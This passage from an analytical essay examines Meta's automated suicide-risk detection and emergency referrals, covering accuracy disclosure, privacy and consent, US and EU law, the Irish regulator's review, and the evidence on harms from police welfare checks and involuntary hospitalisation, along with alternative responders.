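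Meta does not publish the precision or recall of its software or its reviewers in any language. In 2018 Facebook told The New York Times that its scoring system worked in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. According to Srivastava, the video that brought police to the young man's home in Firozabad had a Hindi caption. Either the company has added Hindi since 2018, or something else, such as a user's report, triggered that alert. Srivastava found no published figures on how well the system works in Indian languages.

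The company also does not publish its thresholds. Under its policy, it contacts emergency services when someone is at "immediate risk" of harming themselves, but the policy does not specify what evidence staff need to decide this. Discord's threshold became public only through a company document that emerged after the girl's death in Brazil.

The largest gap is in data on outcomes, and Facebook has given two explanations for it. Its spokeswoman Emily Cain told Marks that the company usually did not know what happened on a visit because first responders kept this confidential, though some reported back. Facebook told The New York Times that it did not track outcomes, for privacy reasons. The first explanation attributes the gap to the responders and the second to the company's own choice, but neither is a good reason for not collecting anonymous totals.

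Cain said Facebook audited its decisions on suicide and self-harm, as it did for other content, so the company must have had some figures on how well its staff followed the rules. She declined to give Marks any details. She was more open about the team that gave possible emergencies their second review, whose members had worked in fields such as law enforcement, suicide hotlines and social services. The London Economic reports that Barnett and Torous had complained that they knew little about the reviewers' credentials. A hospital would test a new scan even if good radiologists were going to read it. The reviewers' relevant experience is likewise reassuring, but it does not show how often they were right.

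Snap and Discord publish detailed counts of reports and enforcement actions, but they disclose no more about accuracy than Meta does.

Meta will soon be able to contact emergency services about conversations with its AI assistant, which will give it a new system to test. Any accuracy Meta has achieved with posts may not carry over, because private chats have no comments from friends. People may also tell a chatbot things they would never post, which could make real emergencies easier to recognise but would also lead the software to flag many people who have dark thoughts and are in no immediate danger. Before the launch, Meta could compare the software's judgements with those of clinicians who read a sample of conversations from consenting users, and publish the results for each language.

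## Privacy, consent and the law

Some people would object to Meta's software even if it made no mistakes, because it searches everyone's posts for signs of a mental health crisis, whether or not users want it to. US law leaves the company largely free to do this. In the European Union, Meta still had not launched the full system by 2022, after years of talks with regulators.

### What a scan can reveal

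The software has to process everyone's posts to find the few people in danger. In the previous section's illustrative example, 999,900 of the million posts came from people in no imminent danger. A company that makes its money from advertising still scored each of those posts for how closely it resembled a suicidal post. Celedonia and colleagues doubt that Facebook can protect such information after its series of data leaks. They add that posts can reveal the health of people who never signed up, such as a user's husband or child.

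Software can also infer things that a person has not chosen to tell anyone. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, describe SAIPH, a research tool that searches public tweets for signs of states such as anxiety and depression. Its developers say it can identify who is likely to develop suicidal thoughts within the next ten days. Someone who had tweeted only about feeling anxious could therefore get a high score for suicidal thoughts they had never mentioned or never had.

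Facebook left features tied to the individual user out of its 2018 system for privacy reasons, according to Kennedy and Ramirez in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*. But SAIPH's developers needed only public tweets, so a user's privacy also depends on what others do with public posts.

A person may suffer if others learn the result. Celedonia and colleagues warn that relatives may cut off someone they discover to be mentally ill, and that family conflict can worsen suicidal thoughts. A rescue can also expose someone, as when the officer in Unnao showed a young man's video to people in his village.

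Suicide risk can be estimated without identifying anyone. In 2018 the Public Health Agency of Canada announced a pilot project with the company Advanced Symbolics, which would use anonymised social media data to predict regional suicide rates. A government could then send more counsellors to the areas that needed them. This protects privacy far better than scoring individuals, but it cannot get immediate help to a particular person.

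### Consent and opting out

Facebook's users accept its terms when they join, and Halsband and Heinrichs count this as consent, though they say it does not make every use of the data acceptable. This consent is weak because Celedonia and colleagues write that users generally seem unaware of the detection system, and people can hardly agree to a system they don't know about. Halsband and Heinrichs suggest adding a passage to the terms in which users explicitly agree that Facebook may contact the emergency services. This would be fairer than saying nothing, but few people read the terms, and anyone who objected would still have to leave the network their friends use.

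Kennedy and Ramirez note that Facebook users cannot opt out of the screening. Users can ignore a helpline message, but they have no say in whether the police come.

The best argument against an opt-out is that the people most at risk might be the most likely to use it. If 2% of users opted out and they included 20% of the people who would later be in danger, the software would miss a fifth of the cases it could have found. But many of these people might have good reasons for opting out, such as a frightening police visit in the past or a wish to tell friends about bad nights without a stranger reading along. Consent would mean little if a company overrode refusals from the people the system was most likely to affect. Friends could still report posts by people who had opted out.

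An opt-out also has a practical problem, because a list of people who had refused suicide screening would itself be a clue to who had suicidal thoughts. Meta could reduce this risk by offering one setting that covered several kinds of automated check.

Meta already offers such choices for other uses of data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), adults in the EU can use a form to object to Meta training its AI on their public posts. Meta also uses facial recognition to find scam adverts that misuse celebrities' faces, but only for public figures who have opted in.

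Celedonia and colleagues would also give platforms legal duties to the people whose data they hold. They draw on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of an "information fiduciary", a company that would owe its users care, loyalty and confidentiality, as a doctor does patients. Mark Zuckerberg has called the idea "intuitive" but asked who would decide what was in people's best interest.

A fiduciary duty would still allow calls to the police, because even doctors may break confidentiality when a patient is a danger to themselves. It would do more to limit other uses of the data, such as advertising. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* describes a precedent. After the regulator raised concerns about Facebook's dating service, the company agreed not to use sensitive data from it, such as users' sexual preference, to target adverts.

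### Whether monitoring silences people

People who fear a report may stop writing openly about how they feel. They would then lose their friends' support, and the software would no longer have the posts it relies on. Twitter users said they would censor themselves when Samaritans launched Radar, and Thea, the young woman who spoke to Grasso, had similar doubts after Facebook sent her a message about helplines. But these are only a few people, and those who dislike monitoring are more likely to speak up than those who do not mind it.

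People also appear to change their wording because of software. Kennedy and Ramirez describe "algospeak", the code words that users adopt to stop platforms from removing their posts, such as "unalive" in discussions of suicide. This is not evidence that anyone is hiding from the police, but a police visit seems a stronger reason to disguise one's words than a deleted post. A classifier trained on older posts may miss code words that friends would often understand.

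Marks has argued that stifling public discussion of suicide could add to the taboo and discourage people from seeking help. In the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*, Tara Hopkins, Instagram's public policy director in Europe, says experts have told the company that letting people admit to such thoughts can reduce stigma.

The critics' complaints about silencing and consent are in tension. If most users do not know about the scanning, it cannot be silencing many of them, but they have not consented to it either. Telling everyone clearly would make their consent more meaningful but might also silence some of them.

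It is unclear how many people would consent to suicide-risk detection. A good survey would include people who have had suicidal thoughts and ask separately about software scoring their posts, a stranger reading them, a helpline message and a police visit, since someone who would welcome the message might dread the visit.

Meta could also look at what people do. Posts that score just above the threshold for review should be very similar to posts that score just below it, except that some of the people who wrote the higher-scoring posts then receive a helpline message. If people just above the threshold later wrote less about their feelings than those just below it, the message would be a likely cause. It would be harder to tell whether they wrote less out of fear or because they had found help.

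### What US law permits

The main US law on emergency disclosure is section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store people's private communications from disclosing the contents. One of its exceptions lets a company disclose them to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes whoever wrote the message. A similar exception covers account records.

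Under the law, a company "may" disclose the information but does not have to, so a company that reads a frightening post and does nothing has not broken this law. The police can ask for data under the same exception, but they need a warrant or another legal order to force the company to hand it over.

The good-faith standard also protects a company that turns out to be wrong. The company does not have to prove that the person was in danger or that its software is accurate, so this law gives it little reason to measure how often it is wrong.

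The emergency exception for the contents of communications allows disclosure only to government bodies. A platform can use it to share a user's private message with the police, but would need another exception, such as the user's consent, to share the message with a charity's crisis line.

Section 2702 limits what a company may disclose, but neither it nor the health privacy law HIPAA stops Facebook from scanning its own users' posts with software.

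Marks also objects on Fourth Amendment grounds. The amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and Celedonia and colleagues cite his concern about "warrantless searches based on opaque suicide predictions". The amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so the problem arises when police act on a prediction they cannot check.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 also prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, including data about health, unless one of its exemptions applies.

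Facebook has said that finding suicidal posts is not collecting health data. An August 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made that position harder to defend in Europe. The court held in a Lithuanian case that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, as the names of officials' partners could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a score suggesting that someone is suicidal looks very much like health data, even if nobody intends it as a diagnosis.

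If the score is health data, Facebook needs an exemption under Article 9. The most plausible ones all have drawbacks.

| Exemption | What it requires | Difficulty for scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | A specific, informed and freely given agreement | Accepting general terms is not enough |
| Vital interests | A need to protect someone's life, where the person concerned cannot give consent | Most of the people scanned are in no danger and could give or refuse consent |
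| Data the person has clearly made public | A deliberate choice to publish it | It may cover a public post, but not one meant for friends |
| Public interest, including public health | A basis in EU or national law, with safeguards | The company has to find a law that covers what it does |

Protecting someone's "vital interests" may well be a sufficient basis for suicide prevention under Article 6. Article 9 also requires the person to be physically or legally incapable of giving consent, as an unconscious patient is. This might cover someone in an acute crisis whom nobody can reach, but it fits poorly with scanning millions of people whom Facebook could have asked beforehand.

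Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the authorities promptly. Suicide is generally not a crime in the EU, so a post about one's own suicidal thoughts does not trigger this duty. Pushing someone else towards suicide is a crime in many countries. If the Brazilian case in which a group urged a 13-year-old girl to take her own life had happened in an EU country with such a law, Discord would probably have had to report it once it learned of it. The Act does not require platforms to search for such cases, because it rules out any general duty to monitor users.

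### How the European dispute unfolded

When Facebook extended detection beyond the United States in November 2017, it left Europe out, apparently because of its own reading of the law and not because a regulator had told it to. British newspapers reported that EU rules had blocked the tool, but the GDPR was still six months from taking effect, and the Data Protection Commission says Facebook first approached it about the tool in early 2019.

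In 2019 Facebook told the Irish regulator that it wanted to introduce the full system, including alerts to police and voluntary organisations about users at risk. The regulator raised concerns during 2019 and 2020, including whether Facebook had a lawful basis and adequate safeguards for such sensitive data. Facebook said it would rely on the public interest exemption in Article 9. The regulator suggested that Facebook first consult public health authorities in Europe. Facebook agreed it had more work to do, but by then the authorities were busy with Covid-19.

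In late 2020, Facebook proposed a more limited version that would only find and remove content that broke its rules. The regulator had no significant concerns, as long as Facebook used the software only for content moderation.

The Data Protection Commission (2021) published this account on 25 February 2021. The same day, The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) reported that the regulator had "paused" and "halted" Facebook's plan. "Paused" fairly describes the effect. The annual report credits the regulator's supervision with postponing or revising three large technology projects, though it does not name them in that passage. But its case study of the suicide tool mentions no order to stop and no finding that the tool was illegal. Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, told The Journal that the project "needed further thinking and analysis" and that Facebook had accepted this.

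Celedonia and colleagues go further and call the tool "banned" in the EU, mainly because Facebook had not obtained users' consent. They cite a 2017 newspaper story for the ban, and their article covers events only up to January 2021, a month before the regulator's report came out. According to that report, Facebook was relying on an exemption other than consent, and the regulator was not yet satisfied. The report does not say that Facebook had to obtain consent.

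The limited version began in November 2020, and its reviewers did not see posts that only software had flagged. According to the Irish Examiner, Hopkins explained that in a small number of cases a reviewer would decide whether to send someone extra resources, and regulators might consider that decision a "mental health assessment", which would make it specially protected data. Automatically deleting a post for breaking a rule involved assessing only the post.

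This explanation is incomplete, because Hopkins also said that reviewers in the EU could still assess posts that users had reported. A reviewer makes the same judgement about the writer's state of mind whether a friend or a program flagged the post. The difference must lie in how the case begins, since a friend's report gives Facebook a specific reason to look at one person, whereas proactive detection examines everyone to find one. The distinction is sensible, but it disadvantages people whose friends do not notice that they are at risk.

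The UK did get the full system, in April 2022. It had kept almost the same text of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 may have helped, because it lets organisations use health data without consent, in some circumstances, to protect children and vulnerable adults from harm. Mosseri does not say which legal basis the company used, but the talks had included the health department, which is similar to the consultation the Irish regulator had suggested.

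### Where the EU stands in 2026

The most recent clear public statement on the EU seems to be from April 2022, when Mosseri wrote that software sent posts to reviewers everywhere except the EU and that he hoped for progress soon. Meta now says only that it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries". The Data Protection Commission's account of supervising Meta during 2025 covers AI training, scam adverts and app developers' access to data, but not the suicide tool. The talks may have stalled or ended without an announcement.

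The matter could end without a formal ruling, because the regulator often lets a product go ahead without approving it. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts at the regulator's request, then made changes including clearer notices and an easier objection form. The regulator says it has "not approved or found compliant" the training and may still use its powers. It could handle the suicide-risk tool in the same way, by accepting a launch with better safeguards and requiring a report on how they worked.

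Meta has brought a narrower feature to the EU. Instagram now tells parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm, according to Digital Watch's *Meta expands AI-powered teen safety protections across its platforms*. The newer alerts about teenagers' conversations with Meta's AI assistant began in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada. In July 2026 Meta said it would offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

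New EU guidance may also affect the 2020 compromise. European data protection authorities have drafted guidelines on how the GDPR and the Digital Services Act interact, and Meta objects that they would require human review of automated safety functions on an "operationally impossible scale". If Meta has read the draft correctly, deleting a suicidal post without human involvement could become harder to justify, and sending it to a person who could offer help might seem legally safer.

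### Whether a company should step in

Halsband and Heinrichs set the law aside and ask whether a company has a moral duty to look for people in danger. In their first example, a passer-by called Alice meets a stranger, Bob, who seems about to end his life. Alice ought to help because Bob's life is at risk, he needs her help, it will probably work, and the burden on her is small compared with what he stands to gain.

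Their second example is Dave, whose maintenance company has cameras that sometimes happen to show a person in danger. Dave should call the emergency services when he sees someone, but he has no duty to buy better cameras and pay staff to watch them all night. Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Facebook likewise must report emergencies it learns about but need not search for them. Their cost argument is less convincing for Meta than for Dave, because Meta is very rich and has already built the system.

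Halsband and Heinrichs also argue that Dave should not necessarily do more, even if he is willing to pay for it. If he watched the screens day and night and went out to people himself, he would learn very private things about strangers without being bound by rescue workers' confidentiality rules. In their view, he should have taken his idea to the public authorities first. They would let Facebook scan posts only if outsiders could test the software and the company kept what it learned confidential.

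Any interference with a person's choices must also have no better alternative and must restrict their freedom as little as possible. Halsband and Heinrichs think there is probably no better way than online detection to find people who share things online that they do not tell a doctor. Celedonia and colleagues point to Denmark, where clinics have offered counselling and practical support to suicidal people nationwide since 2007. Researchers have linked the clinics to long-term reductions of 29% in deaths and 18% in non-fatal attempts. No platform has shown results as good, but a clinic can help only people who reach it. A platform could do some good just by telling people about such clinics.

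Halsband and Heinrichs also criticise governments, describing the EU's position as all or nothing and saying that public authorities have a duty to create rules under which scanning would be acceptable. "All or nothing" was not quite accurate, because the EU already had the limited version when they wrote this in 2022.

Kennedy and Ramirez object to the whole approach, arguing that suicide prevention software treats every wish to die as a symptom of mental illness, when people's motives differ widely. A terminally ill patient who refuses further treatment is in a very different position from a teenager in acute distress. They argue that a wish to die can be rational if others can understand the reasons for it and the person is lucid, realistic about their situation and acting in line with their own values.

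Another objection is that attitudes to suicide differ between and within countries, so one company's software imposes a single view on everyone. In a survey in California, 75.6% of non-Hispanic white people supported physician-assisted death, compared with 59.6% of African Americans. Another study found that students in South Korea tended to think suicide was predictable but that people had no right to prevent it. Neither result shows what people want a platform to do. Someone who supports assisted dying for the terminally ill may still want a friend to call for help if they themselves are in despair after a break-up.

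Halsband and Heinrichs assume the opposite, that many suicide attempts result from illness rather than free choice. An acute crisis can severely limit a person's ability to choose, and stopping an attempt then protects that ability. Many such crises pass quickly. Most of the young people police have described in Uttar Pradesh would struggle to meet Kennedy and Ramirez's own tests of lucidity and realism in the hours after a break-up.

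Defenders of the system would say that, even if some wishes to die are rational, missing an emergency is much worse than making a needless visit. Kennedy and Ramirez anticipate this "better safe than sorry" argument and reply that it, too, usually rests on Western values. They also cite a view among ethicists that, where interests conflict, steering people's choices is acceptable only if the methods are transparent and outsiders can monitor them. The demand for transparency is reasonable, and Meta could meet it without settling whether suicide is ever rational.

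Their objection is strongest against police visits and forced treatment. They also reject helpline messages, but their objection there is much weaker, because a person can close the message in a second.

Their tests would also be very hard to apply to a post. A reviewer with a few sentences and some comments cannot tell whether the writer is lucid or what they have long believed. Meta would have to study years of the writer's posts and messages to find out from data, so software that tried harder to respect people's considered wishes would invade their privacy more. Someone who talks to the person can ask directly, which is a good reason to make the first contact a conversation whenever there is time.

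## What happens when the police arrive

Alicia Raimundo had attempted suicide years earlier, but she was not struggling on the day police came to her hotel room in New York. An acquaintance had mistaken song lyrics she posted on Facebook for a warning. The officers removed her sharp objects and told her they believed she was at risk, according to The Ringer. She lost two hours because of the mistake. Critics argue that such visits can do far more harm than this, even to people who are in danger.

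### The case against an uninvited visit

Claire Kooyman, who lives in Boulder, Colorado, used Facebook to tell friends about her depression and anxiety. She told Grasso that she worried about mental health holds, in which the authorities detain people who have committed no crime because they seem dangerous to themselves or others. In some states the police could keep them in jail if psychiatric units had no room. Kooyman said this had been true in her town until a recent change in the law, and called it "a definite reason to keep your thoughts to yourself".

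Chris Ditunno, a peer specialist at a mental health centre staffed by people with mental illnesses, told Grasso that people with cognitive or developmental disabilities may struggle to respond to police at the door, and that officers may misunderstand them. Someone whose illness distorts their sense of reality may also be badly shaken to learn that a company has read their posts and called the police.

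Trans Lifeline, a US crisis line run by trans people, refuses to send emergency services to callers who do not want them. It contacts the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to someone else, or if child abuse laws require it. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* warns that armed officers may hurt or kill the caller, and that a visit can reveal a young person's gender identity to a hostile family. Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) adds the risks of ambulance and hospital bills, criminal records and, for undocumented callers, deportation.

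Several of these harms, such as debt, family rejection and homelessness, also raise the risk of suicide. A visit could therefore prevent an immediate attempt but make a later one more likely. Police would miss that later risk if they counted everyone they reached as a life saved.

Trans Lifeline's own evidence, an October 2015 survey of about 800 trans people in the United States, is suggestive but hard to interpret. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency workers because of a crisis call, and one in five had been through an involuntary psychiatric hold. If these are shares of all 800, most of the roughly 30% who had called a hotline met emergency workers, unless someone else made many of the calls. People with bad experiences may also have been more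 willing to respond. But the survey shows that fear of a visit can deter people from asking for help, and platforms should expect the same effect.

Crisis lines that send help without consent seem to do it rarely. The 988 Lifeline has said that fewer than 2% of its contacts lead to an emergency dispatch. A 2016 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls from people whom US crisis-line counsellors had judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in 76% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 25%. The study did not follow the callers afterwards, so it cannot show which approach was safer. Unlike people who post on Instagram, the callers had also chosen to contact a crisis line. Even so, the study suggests that many people in immediate danger will accept help if someone talks to them first. A platform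 may call the police about a post before anyone has spoken to the person.

Sally Spencer-Thomas, who ran a suicide prevention foundation, made a similar complaint about the early years of social media. In MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015), she says companies played "hot potato" by passing every worrying post to the authorities, which helped nobody, including the authorities. She thought people in distress wanted their friends to respond. She offered no figures, and "nobody" is surely too strong.

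### Visits that began with a platform

In December 2018 The New York Times reviewed four police reports on visits prompted by Facebook. These reports are still among the few official records of such visits that anyone outside Facebook and the police has examined. The programme did not always work as intended, according to a summary by Advisory Board (2019). Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) describes the results the Times reported as mixed, because police sometimes prevented a suicide and sometimes arrived too late.

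In one case, an officer told an Ohio woman to go to hospital either voluntarily or in custody. A hospital might well record such a visit as voluntary, so official counts of forced hospitalisation could leave out people like her.

When officers arrive too late, the remedy is a faster call or a more accurate location. In the Ohio case, the officer arrived in time, so a faster call would have changed nothing. A clinician who could assess the woman at home might have helped.

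Facebook contacted responders about 3,500 times that year, so four reports are far too few to show how often either problem occurs. In a statement quoted by Advisory Board, Facebook spokeswoman Emily Cain accepted that the company's efforts were "not perfect" but said that, when in doubt, it preferred to get help to people quickly. Acting despite doubt is much more appropriate when the help is a helpline number than when it is a visit that can end in a psychiatric ward.

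The visits in Uttar Pradesh are better documented, because officers there have described them to Srivastava. In Kanpur Dehat, the college student told officers that she had posted her video only for views, but a constable, Rekha Bind, said that the student "didn't even know the video was public". These accounts are hard to reconcile, because someone who wants views needs the public to see the video. A clinician might have asked her about that. The officers, who were "shocked and annoyed", talked to her for more than an hour about the consequences of such posts: police visits, gossiping neighbours and a distressed family. That may well stop her from posting another video, but if she was hiding real distress, it also gave her good reasons to keep hiding it.

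Officers in the state receive almost no training for these conversations. Sanjeev Dubey, who visited the young man in Firozabad, told him about Indian women cricketers who had struggled early in their careers. In Unnao, police talked about their own difficulties, and the 19-year-old there later said they had given him a second life. This is kind, and it may be what some people need at midnight. Dubey also gently mentioned legal consequences. It is unclear what he had in mind, because India's new criminal code, in force since July 2024, dropped the general offence of attempting suicide. Threatening prosecution is also a poor way to start a conversation about why someone wants to die.

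Jay Prakash Singh, the police superintendent in Unnao, accepts that people will not open up to an officer as they would to a psychiatrist. What happens after the officers leave depends mostly on the family, because the plan for telephone counsellors was still under discussion in early 2026. In the meantime, officers could ring Tele-MANAS, the Indian government's 24-hour mental health line, from the person's home and hand over the phone. The person would then speak to a counsellor at least once and know how to reach one again.

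### How often police shoot people in crisis

In the United States, critics worry most about shootings. Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) counts 1,314 people killed by police in 2025. Of these, 260 showed signs of mental illness, and in 231 of those cases police were responding to a call for service, such as a 911 call. Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) counts at least 116 deaths after reports of erratic behaviour or a mental health crisis. This smaller figure leaves out people who showed signs of mental illness but died after police answered a call about something else, such as a robbery.

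Neither figure covers welfare checks alone. The best source on those is *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025), which draws on public records of 10,615 people whom US police shot and wounded or killed between 2015 and 2020. Police shot 156 of them during welfare checks and another 631 after responding to a suicidal or behavioural health crisis, a combined average of about 131 people a year.

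When police shoot someone on a wellbeing check, the person often dies. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024), an earlier analysis of shootings in the same years, found that these checks were among the encounters in which gunshot injuries were most often fatal. The analysis doesn't show how likely a check is to end in a shooting, because the researchers had no records of the checks that ended peacefully.

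As a very rough estimate, police in the United States shoot someone on about one crisis visit in 9,000. This assumes one visit for each of the about 1.2 million times a year that doctors there hospitalise someone against their will. Some of those patients never met a police officer, but many police visits do not end in hospital, so the true risk could be higher or lower. If Meta made 5,000 referrals a year in the United States (an invented number), this rate would mean one shooting roughly every two years.

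The risk also varies widely between visits. In the shootings that involved mental health or substance use, 81% of the people shot had threatened or used violence against others, according to news reports that often relied on the police account. More than half had a gun or a replica. But 245 people, or 10%, had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. A reviewer at Meta can seldom tell from a post whether there is a gun in the house, and an officer who has been told only that someone is suicidal may prepare for violence.

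Shootings are only part of the harm. Police also use Tasers, batons and other less lethal force on people in crisis, and these cases rarely make the news. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025), a two-year investigation, identified thousands of them.

These numbers should not be applied to other countries. Most police officers in Britain do not carry guns, and the officers who spoke to Srivastava described visits that were mostly talking. Fear, embarrassment and forced treatment are more likely to carry over.

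### What a forced hospital stay does

Police in Pittsburgh handcuffed a man named Banks during a mental health crisis and took him to hospital, where an officer petitioned for doctors to keep him. His stay lasted nearly two weeks. PublicSource reports that the stay both helped and harmed him.

It is hard to tell which effect is more common because doctors tend to hospitalise the people who seem to be in most danger. If those patients later die more often than the ones sent home, the hospital may have harmed them, or they may have been more ill to begin with.

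*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses differences between doctors to study the effects of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. People brought to an emergency department for an involuntary evaluation usually see whichever doctor is free next, and some doctors are much more likely to hospitalise than others. Doctors at the 5th percentile hospitalise 64% of the people they evaluate, while those at the 95th hospitalise 93%. Chance therefore decides whether some patients stay or go home, much as it would in a randomised trial.

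Suppose a lenient doctor and a strict one each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor hospitalises 930 and the lenient one 640, and three more of the strict doctor's patients die within three months. Since the two groups were alike on arrival and the doctors differed only in whom they hospitalised, the extra deaths must come from the 290 additional patients the strict doctor hospitalised. Three deaths among 290 people is an increase of about one percentage point in the risk of death.

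Researchers studied 16,630 first evaluations and 424 doctors between 2014 and 2023. They found that for patients whose cases were judgement calls, hospitalisation raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the chance of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%.

The results cover only judgement calls, which made up about 43% of the evaluations. If every doctor would hospitalise a patient, no similar patients are sent home for comparison. Patients whom every doctor would release are excluded for the same reason. Emanuel and colleagues stress in the study's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. People in the most obvious danger may benefit a great deal.

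Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. Patients' earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the quarter after the evaluation, and more of them moved into homeless shelters. They were no more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care. The county's response was unusually frank, perhaps because one of the researchers, Pim Welle, works for it. In its *Statement from DHS* (2025), Allegheny County DHS accepts that the system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend" and calls for new models of care.

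### What this means for platform referrals

The Allegheny study found harm among patients who were judgement calls, meaning that some doctors would hospitalise them and others would not, unlike someone who has already harmed themselves and would go to hospital whichever doctor they saw. Meta probably refers many people who are judgement calls, such as someone who wrote a frightening post but seems calm when the officer arrives.

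The size of that harm depends on how many referrals end in a forced hospital stay, a number Meta does not publish. In an earlier invented example, 1,000 police visits saved five lives. If 100 of those visits ended in forced hospital stays that were judgement calls, and each stay raised the risk of death within three months by one percentage point, there would be about one extra death. The visits would still prevent more deaths than they caused, but a responder who sent fewer people to hospital might do better.

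This calculation is only a rough guide. The study excluded under-18s, who are a large part of Instagram's audience, and people who had been evaluated before. It counted suicides and overdoses together, and some of the overdoses were accidental. Pennsylvania lets an emergency doctor hold someone for up to five days, while three is common elsewhere. Everyone in the study had already gone to an emergency department, so its main result does not measure the effect of a police visit that ends without a trip to the hospital.

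Emanuel and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the evaluation itself. When a relative or friend requests one, a county official decides whether to approve it. Some officials approve far more requests than others, and the study used this variation to estimate the effect. Being taken in for an evaluation had no statistically significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a serious harm or a benefit. Police can order an evaluation without asking an official, so this part of the study excluded the people they brought in and provides little evidence about police visits prompted by a call from Facebook.

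### When only the police can get there

Defenders of police visits can point to people like the young man in Ghaziabad, whom officers found unconscious. He could not have read a counsellor's message or agreed to be helped. Trans Lifeline's rule would be very hard to defend in a case like his, although it may still be right for a crisis line that its callers would otherwise avoid.

A visitor can also do things that nobody can do by phone. While Devendra Kumar Awasthi was with the young man in Unnao, he happened to notice a second, hidden means of suicide in the room. In Etawah, another district of Uttar Pradesh, police found a 23-year-old in immediate physical danger after he posted about ending his life. He was short of money and preparing for competitive exams. The officers gave him water and calmed him down, which took no clinical training.

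The police can trace a phone, break down a door and come at two in the morning. Joseph Gerace, a sheriff in New York State, welcomed Facebook's calls for this reason. "We're not intruding on people's personal lives," he told CNBC, as TheBlaze reported. Many of the people visited would call it an intrusion, but the visits save some of their lives.

These arguments are strongest when someone is already injured or about to act and nobody else can find them. They do not show that police should go to everyone Meta refers, or that an officer should go alone.

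### Who else could go

In the United States, a mobile crisis team usually includes a mental health worker, sometimes with a paramedic or someone who has been through a crisis themselves. The team can assess a person at home and arrange care for the following days.

| Responder | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Trace a phone, force entry, come at any hour | Often little training in mental health |
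| Ambulance crew | Treat injuries and take someone to hospital | May wait for police if the scene could be dangerous |
| Mobile crisis team | Assess the person, calm them and arrange follow-up | Missing in many places, especially at night |
| 988 counsellor | Talk by phone, text or chat at any hour | Cannot help someone who does not answer |

All 50 US states had mobile crisis teams in 2024, 2,448 in total, according to Human Rights Watch. But only 34 states covered their whole territory, and only 28 had teams working around the clock. In Uttar Pradesh, most of Meta's alerts arrive late at night. If the same is true in the United States, many alerts would arrive when the local team was off duty.

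San Antonio, Texas, had a programme that sent clinicians and paramedics with police to some 911 calls. In 2023 police killed Melissa Perez, who was having a mental health crisis. The programme's clinicians did not reach her, partly because of its limited hours. The city later expanded the programme, according to Axios' *Civil rights lawyer Ben Crump calls for mental health reform in policing* (2025). A clinician was present at only 21 of the 2,454 shootings in which Ward and colleagues identified mental health or substance use problems. Clinicians may prevent shootings, but the low number could simply reflect how rarely they accompanied police.

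A platform cannot easily avoid involving the police. A 911 call nearly always brings them; Trans Lifeline's *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* warns that most dispatchers will not send an ambulance alone. In many areas 988 counsellors can arrange a mobile team, but 988 tells platforms to call 911 when the risk is imminent. A company would also need the user's consent, or another legal exception, to pass a private message to a charity's crisis line.

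Asking for consent would solve the legal problem and might make the visit unnecessary. When a reviewer sees a worrying post with no sign that an attempt has begun, the company could offer to have a counsellor call or message within minutes. If the person accepted, the counsellor could ask about weapons, family and plans, and arrange a mobile team if needed. If the person did not reply, the reviewer would have to decide how long to wait. A long wait could be fatal, so this approach would be unsafe for anyone who seemed to have already begun an attempt.

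For the remaining cases, the company could tell the 911 dispatcher whether the post mentioned a weapon or a threat to anyone else, instead of saying only that the user is suicidal. It could also ask for a clinician to go with the officers. The dispatcher would decide whom to send, but with better information than officers have had in many of these encounters.

### Right Care, Right Person

Police in England and Wales have turned down many requests for welfare checks under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, which began in Humberside, in the north of England, in 2020. In July 2023 the government, the NHS and police leaders signed a national agreement to extend it across England, and Welsh forces have adopted it too. The policy is based on the idea that health and social care workers should handle health and social care problems, and that officers who spend hours on such calls are not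 available to deal with crime.

Under the agreement, police attend a health-related call if they need to investigate a crime, or if there is a real and immediate risk that someone will die or suffer serious harm. The second test comes from human rights law, which requires the police to act on such risks. Call handlers apply it to what the caller tells them. If a housing officer reports that a tenant has missed two appointments and seemed low last week, the handler will probably suggest contacting the tenant's doctor or the local mental health team. If the tenant has just sent a message saying goodbye, the police should go.

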